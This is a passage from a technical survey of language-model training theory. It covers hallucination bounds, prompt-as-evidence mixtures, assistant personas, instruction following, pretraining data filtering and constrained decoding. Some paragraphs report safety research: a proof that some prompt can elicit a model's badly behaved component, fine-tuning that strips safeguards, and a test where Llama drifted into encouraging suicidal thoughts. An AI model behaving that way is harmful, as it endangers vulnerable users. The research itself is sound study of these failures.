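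Cross-entropy training pushes a model towards calibration. Take a group A, such as all texts with a probability above some threshold. Multiply their probabilities by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. The loss changes by

− P(A) ln s + ln(1 − Q(A) + s Q(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is Q(A) − P(A), the same predicted-minus-observed difference as in the gradient on a logit. If the slope isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. For example, if A has 40 percent of the model's probability but makes up 50 percent of fresh text, setting s to 1.5 corrects the mismatch and lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. Kalai and colleagues measure miscalibration by δ, the size of this difference.

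The argument assumes that the network is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that the loss is measured on fresh text. A model that has memorized its corpus is calibrated to the corpus but not to P, because it assigns no probability to true statements missing from the corpus.

There is little evidence on whether real models are calibrated. OpenAI published calibration charts for GPT-4 in 2023, based on multiple-choice questions. The base model was well calibrated, so options it gave a 70 percent probability were right about 70 percent of the time. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) points out that its theory requires a different kind of calibration, which concerns the statements a model writes freely. Calibration on single tokens is not enough either, because a trigram model, which predicts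 each token from the previous two, is calibrated token by token but writes mostly gibberish.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala assume ideal training data, in which every document is true and states at most one fact. The facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that no rule connects them. One of their examples is a report that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Nothing else in the corpus helps determine whether such a report is true.

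Some of the true statements that people will write next are not in the corpus. Their total probability under P is the *missing mass*. Good's 1953 estimate puts it close to the share of training statements that occur exactly once, which Kalai and Vempala call the *monofact* rate. Suppose the missing mass is 0.2. In the simplest case, the model gives all unseen statements the same probability, so they form one group, and calibration requires the group's total probability to be 0.2 under Q, as it is under P. Q spreads this 0.2 evenly over the whole group, although P puts all of it on the true statements. If the group contains a thousand false lunch reports for every true one, nearly all of the 0.2 goes to false reports.

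The general result holds for any training method. With n training documents, the following is true with probability at least 99 percent:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last two terms are small when the corpus is large and each fact has many false alternatives. The theorem assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true, although Kalai and Vempala also prove a version that allows some variation. In their example, half of all posts about who ate what appear only once, so a calibrated model would hallucinate in about half of the posts it writes on that subject.

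### Writing compared with checking

Kalai and colleagues prove a similar bound with a different argument, which also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". They show that a model that rarely writes errors could be used to tell valid text from errors. So if nobody can learn to tell the two apart, a calibrated model must write errors.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and defines a test called *Is-It-Valid*. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution P, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. A program can take the test with any language model Q by labelling a text valid if Q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E.

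The program can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts some share of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model writes errors at least that often. If it rejects some share of the valid texts, then by calibration about the same share of the model's own output is below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Each kind of item makes up half of the test, so adding the two shares gives

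error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Each birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose a model has learned the right date for four fifths of the questions and spreads its probability evenly over the year for the rest. On those questions, each day has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies a fifth of the valid items and none of the errors, so it gets a tenth of the whole test wrong. Since δ is zero here, the model's error rate is at least 0.2 − 2/364, or 0.195. Its actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199.

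The same inequality explains why language models rarely misspell words. Correct spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn, so the misclassification rate is low and the bound is close to zero.

To get a number from a corpus, Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate* as the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number N of training examples. Answers of "I don't know" do not count. If the right answers are random and unrelated to each other, then for any training method, with probability at least 99 percent,

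error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question. They also prove that an efficient training method can produce a calibrated model with an error rate only slightly above the singleton rate. The table gives both bounds for birthdays when the singleton rate is 0.2:

| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Error rate of any model is at least | A calibrated model can achieve at most |
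|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | no bound | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.077 − δ | 0.212 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.180 − δ | 0.201 |

The lower bound rises with N because a larger sample makes the estimate more certain. This doesn't mean that more data makes models worse, since more data would usually lower the singleton rate, although slowly if facts follow a power law. N is the number of questions with answers, not the number of tokens, so even a huge corpus may have too few examples of one kind of fact for a strong bound.

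### Where the bound does not apply

The bound subtracts δ, so a miscalibrated model can avoid errors altogether. For example, a model never errs if it gives the right date when the corpus contains it and otherwise writes "I don't know". If the people who wrote the data always gave a date, this model has a δ of 0.2, which cancels the singleton rate.

Likelihood training penalizes a model for saying "I don't know." Suppose a question asks for a day of the year and does not appear in the corpus. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 days has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats. A model that gives "I don't know" a probability of 99 percent and spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over the days has a loss of 10.5 nats, because the new text contains a date. Kalai and Vempala note that writers seldom stop mid-sentence to admit that they don't know how the sentence ends.

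Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would not hallucinate. A base model that matched the distribution P exactly would not hallucinate either if P contained only truths, but learning P exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

The bound also does not explain errors about facts that the corpus repeats. If every birthday in the corpus appeared at least twice, the singleton rate would be zero. Kalai and Vempala expect most published articles to appear more than once, since they tend to be listed in indexes, on web pages and in other articles' references. Models have nevertheless been notorious for inventing references. Court cases are probably repeated in the same way, yet a court fined lawyers $5,000 for a filing that cited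 invented ones. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause of such errors.

*Systematic* facts, such as which of two numbers is larger, follow rules that a model can learn from other examples. Errors about them can come from misspecification, meaning that the type of model used cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, so it must assign the same probabilities to completions of "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". If the choices are "her mind" and "his mind" and both prompts are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the only D.

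Real corpora also contain falsehoods, which the theorem excludes, so the actual error rate may be well above the bound.

### Tests on small models

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. In the first experiment, each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year from the film database IMDb. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the previous one, on 10,000 facts and generated 10,000 new lists from each model.

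As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration also increased, so the bound allows a hallucination rate below the monofact rate.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting some training examples twice. In a corpus of 5,000 facts, double-counting 312 of them, about 6 percent, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. The extra counts raised the probability the model assigned to facts it had seen, which left less for everything else. Counting every example twice had no effect, because the extra counts cancelled when the program rescaled them into probabilities.

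In a second experiment, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and two sizes of T5, a Google model from 2019, on invented biographies. The monofact rate ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent, and lower rates again led to less hallucination. On data with a monofact rate of 27.65 percent, they repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucination in the small T5 model fell by about 40 percent, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

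This result did not hold for GPT-2. Repetition late in training increased hallucination in both model sizes, while repetition early in training reduced it by 8 to 10 percent. GPT-2 is a better guide to current chat systems because most of them share its basic design. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces verbatim memorization, but it can also turn a fact that appeared several times into one that appears once.

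### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that even if calibration causes hallucination, training a miscalibrated model prevents it only if the model stops making new statements. They define the *innovation rate* as the probability that a model writes a statement absent from its training data. A model with an innovation rate of zero never hallucinates, because its training data are all true.

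For the converse, let K be the largest possible number of true statements and |U| the number of unseen statements. Like Kalai and Vempala, Das and Srivastava assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true, and

expected hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/|U|)

If there are a million truths and a billion unseen statements, then on average at least 99.9 percent of the probability a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. This bound has no term for calibration or corpus size.

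The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about unseen statements. In real text, many new sentences are true because they reword or follow from old ones. Das and Srivastava tested a case where their assumption probably fails, using n-gram models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and automatic judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and the share of failures closely tracked the innovation rate. But n-gram models often write garbled text, and a text can pass for a review without being true, so the experiment is weak evidence about factual errors in large models.

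Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume that the training data make some unseen statements, the *frontier*, more plausible than the rest, and that each frontier statement has a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of true to false frontier statements that a model writes is then expected to lie between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model should write roughly one false frontier statement for each true one.

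When models were trained to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, training sets with more monofacts (facts that appear only once) led to more correct proposals in both tasks. If this holds more widely, a developer who lowers the monofact rate to reduce hallucination may also make the model produce fewer true statements that nobody has written yet.

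### Validity and breadth

A system that only wrote "I am a language model" would never state a falsehood. Theorists have separately studied how much a system must leave out to stay valid. They define a language as any set of strings, so the set of all true statements can be treated as a language.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The algorithm has a list of candidate languages, each with infinitely many strings. The adversary secretly picks one and reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each, the algorithm outputs a string that the adversary has not yet shown. Nobody tells the algorithm whether its output belongs to the language.

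Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single algorithm works for every countable list of languages (one we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on). After a finite number of steps, it produces only valid outputs. This was surprising because Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that an algorithm in the same setting cannot in general identify which language the adversary picked.

Their algorithm may produce only a narrow part of the language. For example, suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains all whole numbers, and for each number a, another contains only the whole numbers from a upwards. If the smallest number seen so far is −50, an algorithm can safely output numbers larger than any it has seen, but it cannot determine whether −51 is valid. Outputting −51 is an error if the language starts at −50, but excluding everything below −50 misses infinitely many valid strings if the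 language contains all whole numbers. The algorithm faces the same problem below the smallest number seen, however many numbers the adversary reveals.

In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that this conflict is general. If no algorithm can identify the true language from a list of candidates, no generator that writes token by token can eventually produce all of that language's unseen strings and nothing else. This holds even when the examples are sampled at random instead of chosen by an adversary, and it covers most interesting lists. The paper relates breadth to a finite forward KL divergence and validity to a finite reverse one. Likelihood training minimizes only the forward divergence.

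The impossibility no longer holds if the algorithm also receives examples of strings outside the language. It can then achieve both validity and full breadth for every countable list. The likelihood loss uses only positive examples, but post-training can supply negative ones.

Accepting less than full breadth also helps. *Density* is the share of the language that an algorithm's outputs cover, measured with the strings in a fixed order. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes a guarantee that, for every countable list of languages, an algorithm can stay valid in the limit while its outputs have a density of at least one half. Allowing errors does not always raise the density. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a list of languages for which it stays at zero whatever proportion of errors the algorithm is allowed to make.

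These theorems concern which strings a generator can produce, not how often it produces them. A softmax model can produce every string, so it has full breadth but fails the test of validity, even if its chance of writing a falsehood is 1 in 10⁵⁰. The monofact bounds are more informative about real models because they bound the rate of falsehoods.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" where a base model would write a random date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways of grading models discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

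"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks, including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to grade responses from 1 to 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For example, suppose two models face 1,000 questions. Both have learned the answers to 700. On the other 300, model 1 writes "I don't know" and model 2 gives an answer with a 20 percent chance of being right:

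| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 240 |
| Score with no penalty | 700 | 760 |
| Score with t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 700 | 520 |
| Score with t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | 700 | 40 |
| Score with t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | 700 | −1,400 |

Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such thresholds, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if the best-known rankings still reward guessing. If a benchmark states its threshold, a model can adjust how often it abstains, and a single model could do best at every threshold.

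Letting a model search the web or a database reduces hallucinations, but when the search finds nothing, a guess still scores better than "I don't know" under the usual grading.

The usual grading rewards guessing as a matter of arithmetic. It is less certain that this causes hallucinations in released models, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. Their examples of errors come from models available in May 2025, so these examples do not show how often newer systems hallucinate or abstain. Das and Srivastava wrote in May 2026 that hallucination persisted in state-of-the-art systems, but they did not measure how often those systems hallucinate.

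## How training sources and prompts decide which kind of text appears

A training corpus contains news reports, recipes, court judgments, forum quarrels and thousands of other kinds of text, and one model has to fit them all. We can write the data distribution as a *mixture* of sources:

P(x) = w₁ P₁(x) + w₂ P₂(x) + … + w_n P_n(x)

Here P₁ is the distribution of texts from the first source, and w₁ is the share of all texts that come from it. The equation holds however we divide the texts, whether by website, author or tone. A prompt rarely includes the name of its source, but it is more probable under some sources than others, so it provides information about which kind of text comes next.

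### Updating the odds of a source

Bayes' rule shows how much a prompt changes the probability of a source. In odds form it is

odds given the prompt = odds before the prompt × P_source(prompt) / P_rest(prompt)

where P_rest is the distribution of text from all the other sources. Suppose sarcastic forum replies make up 0.1 percent of the mixture, so their odds before the prompt are 1 to 999. Suppose also that each sentence of the prompt is 2.7 times as probable in a sarcastic reply as elsewhere, given the sentences before it. Every sentence then multiplies the odds by 2.7:

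| Sentences in the prompt | Probability that the source is sarcastic replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 12.6% |
| 7 | 51% |
| 10 | 95% |

The prediction for the next token is an average of the sources' predictions, weighted by how probable each source is given the prompt:

P(next token | prompt) = Σ_s P(s | prompt) × P_s(next token | prompt)

After seven sarcastic sentences, about half of the sampled continuations would be sarcastic. A sentence that is 2.7 times as probable in non-sarcastic text as in sarcastic text would offset the effect of one of those seven.

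Because the evidence multiplies, a slightly longer prompt can make up for a source being much rarer. If sarcastic replies were a hundred times rarer, the prompt would need only about five more sentences to reach the same odds. Nobody has to label the sources, because these averages are the conditional probabilities of P itself, and a model that matched P would reproduce them.

### An instruction is evidence about what follows

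A base model continues an instruction as it would any other text. Suppose the prompt is "List three causes of the First World War," and 60 percent of the pages in the corpus that contain this sentence are exam papers, which continue with another question. Another 30 percent are study guides, which continue with a list of causes, and the remaining 10 percent are forum posts, where the replies tell the writer to do their own homework. A base model that perfectly fits this corpus would list the causes in only 30 percent of its samples.

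Adding a line with the word "Answer:" changes this. If that line comes next in half of the study guides, 1 in 100 exam papers and 1 in 50 forum posts, then by Bayes' rule, adding it raises the probability that the text is a study guide from 30 to 95 percent. The extra word works because it is rare in the other two sources, not because it makes the request more forceful.

Developers used prompts to build early assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Askell and colleagues did this in 2021. They began the prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was helpful, so the most probable continuation of the next conversation was another helpful response.

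A prompt is evidence about what kind of text comes next, but it can't impose a rule on that text. Honest people, liars and writers of logic puzzles all write "Every statement below is true", so putting that sentence in a prompt selects the texts that come after it, including those with false statements. Selecting only texts whose statements are all true would require conditioning on a property of the finished text, which is much harder to compute.

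### Learning a task from examples

The idea that a prompt selects a hidden source became prominent through work on *in-context learning*, in which a model performs a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a simplified corpus in which every document has a hidden *concept*, such as the format of a short biography. The concept sets the probabilities of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. When the examples in a prompt share a concept, each one multiplies the odds of that concept, as the sarcastic sentences did.

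Lists of examples don't read like ordinary text, though. A biography goes from a person's nationality to their occupation, while a list of examples may jump to another person's name. Xie and colleagues prove that the examples still identify the concept if each one provides more evidence for it than the unnatural transitions between examples can take away. If each example favors the right concept over any other by 2 nats on average, and the transitions can take away at most 1.5 nats, the odds grow by a factor of at least e^0.5, or about 1.65, per example. If the transitions could take away 2.5 nats, the theorem would no longer guarantee that the examples identify the concept.

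The proof assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept occurs in the corpus. In experiments on small artificial corpora, transformers and recurrent networks both learned from examples in the prompt, and this ability depended on the documents having hidden concepts. But larger networks learned from the examples more accurately than smaller ones even at the same training loss, which a theory about the training distribution alone cannot explain.

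The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a later bound on the error of an ideal predictor for such mixtures. The bound is log(N)/τ for N components and a prompt of length τ, so increasing N from a thousand to a million only doubles it.

### Real models are not exact Bayesian predictors

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether real models update in this way. The test relies on the fact that somebody who updates correctly can't expect in advance to move the forecast in a particular direction. For example, suppose a coin comes from one of two equally likely sources, which give heads 90 percent and 10 percent of the time. The first toss has a 50 percent chance of heads. Under Bayes' rule, the chance of heads on the second toss rises to 82 percent after a head and falls to 18 percent after a tail. Those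 two results are equally likely, so the average forecast for the second toss is still 50 percent.

This is the *martingale* property, and every Bayesian predictor has it for data whose order doesn't matter. In three experiments, language models violated it. Their uncertainty also did not change with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

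This is convincing as a statement about exact inference, and it is unsurprising for models that only approximate P, but it doesn't show that prompts fail to shift the balance between sources. The odds calculation is still a reasonable guide to the direction a prompt moves the output, but developers can't rely on its percentages.

### Authors who disagree

Sources can also be individual authors with different beliefs. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, including their contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, none labeled by author, and trained a small recurrent network on them.

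Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent were consistent with a type A author, 33 percent with a type B author and 36 percent only with type O. So the network had learned to write each article as a single type of author would, although its articles contradicted each other. Andreas could also identify the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98 percent accuracy. When he set the initial state to the average for type A articles, 89 percent of the output was type A.

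Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings. One unit in the network indicated whether a review was positive or negative with 92 percent accuracy, and fixing that unit's value changed the tone of the reviews the network generated.

A model trained on authors who disagree has no single belief for a developer to correct. Its output depends on which author the context suggests, and that context includes the text it has already generated. In one of Andreas's examples, the model happens to sample the claim that rutabagas are sentient, so a good prediction of the next sentence must fit an author who believes this. Andreas cautions that real models infer authors much less cleanly than his small network did and often produce contradictory claims within one text.

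### Personas in assistants

Recent work applies the same idea to assistants. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the text. According to the *persona selection model* of Marks and colleagues, likelihood training teaches a model to write in many personas, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

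Part of the evidence for this theory is that assistants sometimes write as if they were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude model, which was running a vending business, promised a customer a delivery in person and described its navy blue blazer and red tie. The first case has a simpler explanation. Nearly everyone who has written about sugar cravings is human, so "our ancestors" is common in such texts, and a model could reproduce the phrase without adopting a persona.

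Measurements inside the networks are more informative. For *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They asked 240 questions in each role under five prompts and averaged each model's activations over its responses for that role. They then looked for the directions in which these averages differed most between roles.

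The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay towards one end, with bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma on the same responses, they found almost identical directions, so the differences between roles probably come from the original corpus. This is evidence about how the base model represents text it reads, but it does not show that the model would write in these roles equally well.

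*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It found directions for character traits very early in training. Adding a base model's directions to the activations of its post-trained versions still changed their behavior. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that further training on stories about human characters can transfer those characters' traits to the Assistant, even though the stories never mention the Assistant.

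Lu and colleagues also followed the models through long conversations. Coding and other well-defined tasks kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the models' nature moved them away. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Restricting the activations to their normal range reduced harmful responses without lowering measured ability. The researchers conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

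Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their theory explains. Reinforcement learning can reward text that no writer in the corpus would have produced, in which case no reweighting of the original sources describes the result. In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one reader thought it especially important to ask whether models stay persona-like as developers do more reinforcement learning.

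### How often assistants follow instructions

In post-training, developers train the model on conversations in which the response does what the user asked, so an instruction becomes strong evidence that a compliant response comes next. Researchers can measure how strong this evidence is for constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword.

IFEval, the standard test of instruction following, has 541 prompts with 25 types of checkable instruction. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses its two strict measures, which are the percentage of instructions met and the percentage of prompts with every instruction met. The second can be much lower. If a model meets each of a prompt's three instructions 90 percent of the time, independently, it meets all three only 73 percent of the time.

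A model that scores well on IFEval may not follow other instructions as well. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 constraint types that models had not been trained on, and found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints. The test remained difficult even after training to follow precise instructions. These results suggest that post-training can teach a model particular constraints without teaching it to follow instructions in general. They date from July 2025, so they don't show how well the newest models generalize.

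*Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) describes two broader tests. MulDimIF has 1,200 samples, at four levels of difficulty, that a program can check. FollowBench includes constraints on style and situation. A program can't check style, so FollowBench uses another language model as the judge. Many of the constraints people use in practice are also ones a program can't check.

Even a perfect score would not establish a hard constraint. If a model passed all 541 prompts, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as 1 in 180, at 95 percent confidence. Benchmark prompts also come from people who want the model to comply, and other users may write prompts that make a violation more likely.

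In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) consider a model that is a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. They prove that some prompt makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad component alone, provided the bad component has a weight above zero and stays statistically distinguishable from the good one. Since a softmax model gives every text some probability, whether the result applies to real models depends mainly on whether they contain components that are distinct enough. The result concerns the model's own probabilities, not a system that also screens prompts or responses.

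### Removing documents from the corpus

Developers can also change the mixture by leaving out text they don't want the model to learn from. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest open experiment of this kind, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology documents that could help someone make a weapon.

Their filter first searched for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". The stronger version removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a small classifier then checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share of documents removed in that phase to 5 percent. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

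The researchers measured knowledge with a public multiple-choice test on biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent on this test, so they removed questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the alternatives, and in this format the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering the training data had little effect on scores on general knowledge and common-sense tests.

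The effect was also hard to reverse. The filtered models still had little of this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about the relevant biology. The best post-training safeguards withstood less than a tenth as much. Even further training on only ordinary Wikipedia text quickly weakened those safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

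These models were weaker than other open models of their size, and a multiple-choice test is only a rough measure of the ability to do harm. The experiment also does not show what a developer loses by removing a twelfth of the documents, many of them harmless, because standard tests may miss the resulting gaps in the model's knowledge.

### What filtering leaves

A filtered model can still use information from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. A model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, unless the developer also restricts what it can find.

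A model can also infer deleted facts from the data that remains. If a developer deleted every statement of the distance from Paris to Lyon, the model could still estimate it from the cities' coordinates. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the missing knowledge with deliberate misinformation, but this did not suppress the knowledge any better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.

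Filtering has worked less well for toxic language than for scientific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because an insulting tone requires no precise knowledge, while a scientific fact comes from a small number of documents. The mixture view gives a similar explanation. Removing nine tenths of the sarcastic replies from the earlier corpus would make sarcasm ten times rarer by default, but two or three more sarcastic sentences in the prompt would restore the odds. The model could probably still learn how sarcasm works from the remaining tenth, but a fact that appeared only in the deleted documents would be much harder to recover.

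### Removing single tokens

Filtering whole documents removes harmless text along with harmful text and misses short harmful passages in documents that otherwise look harmless. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from brief quotations in English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology.

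In one version, *loss masking*, the medical tokens stay in the network's context, but the training program excludes them from the loss, so the network isn't trained to predict them. In the other version, the program also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

In the largest model, replacing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text so much that a model trained on unfiltered text could match it with one 7,000th of the computation. For document filtering, the reduction in computation was about 30-fold. Both reductions grew with model size. When the two methods produced the same loss on medical text, token filtering also harmed the prediction of biology articles less.

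On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance, but they did not do noticeably worse in other subjects. Their written answers to common health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. The exams are better evidence than the loss, because masking acts directly on the loss. But even the largest of these models is small, and we do not know whether dangerous knowledge is as easy to separate from useful knowledge as medicine is from the rest of biology.

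A model may need to know a subject to recognize requests it should refuse, and earlier studies of toxic text had found that filtering could make this harder. Rathi and Radford, however, found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

### Labelling text instead of removing it

A developer who wants a model to learn from bad text without imitating it can label the text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to mark each sentence in the corpus as "good" or "bad", with the marker placed before the sentence. They trained the model with the ordinary likelihood loss, then started every generated text with the "good" marker. In the mixture view, the markers divide the corpus into two sources, and starting with "good" gives the model very strong evidence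 for the good source.

Researchers trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens and compared five methods for constraining their output on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following a style guide for Python code. On the first task, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labelled training text. But the same classifier labelled the corpus and scored the output, so the figures leave out any offensive text it misses. If 1 percent of a corpus is offensive and the classifier misses a tenth of it, about 0.1 percent of the sentences marked "good" are offensive, and a model that perfectly fits the labelled corpus will reproduce such sentences at that rate.

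Training with labels reduced the model's general ability less than filtering out documents did. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering reduced bad text about as well as labels, but on two of the three tasks it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, and they used similarity to GPT-3 as a measure of general ability. Models trained with labels were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but they did worse on programming problems and their output was somewhat less varied.

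Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels late. The score for personal information, where lower is better, was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. When the researchers used another model to search for prompts that led to bad text, the models trained with labels were much more resistant than ordinary ones, but their scores still rose in every round.

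The method followed CTRL, a 2019 model trained on documents with their source written at the start, and has had several successors. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes methods that attach a quality score to each text so that a developer can later request high-scoring text. Google labelled only part of the corpus for its PaLM 2 model and still reduced toxicity, according to Korbak and colleagues. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) mentions another study in which marking junk documents helped a model use its capacity more efficiently.

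Labels can't stop a model from learning what bad text contains, because the model still trains on that text. They also depend on the prompt including the right label. Developers can add it automatically to every prompt on their own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* says the effect of training with labels and then generating text without them is still unclear.

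## Enforcing a rule on the outputs of a fixed model

A developer can leave a model's weights unchanged and use a second program to restrict its outputs or its choice of next token. This can turn a rule into a hard constraint, which likelihood training cannot do. The program needs an exact test for the rule, such as a parser that accepts only valid JSON, a format that software uses to exchange data.

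### The target distribution

Let C be the set of texts that meet the rule, and let Q(C) be the total probability that the model gives them. The usual target is the model distribution restricted to C and rescaled:

Q(x | C) = Q(x) / Q(C) if x is in C, and 0 otherwise

The target distribution is the model's distribution Q conditioned on the set C of permitted texts. If one permitted text is three times as probable as another under Q, it is still three times as probable under the target. Among all distributions R that put no probability outside C, the target has the smallest divergence KL(R||Q), which equals −ln Q(C), or about 6.9 nats if one output in a thousand meets the rule. In this sense the target changes the model as little as the rule allows, so it also keeps the model's faults. For example, if a true statement and a false one both meet the rule, their relative probabilities do not change.

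To sample from the target one token at a time, a program needs the *continuation probability* c of a partial text. This is the chance that the finished text will meet the rule if the model completes it by ordinary sampling. By Bayes' rule,

Q(v | context, C) = Q(v | context) × c(context, v) / c(context)

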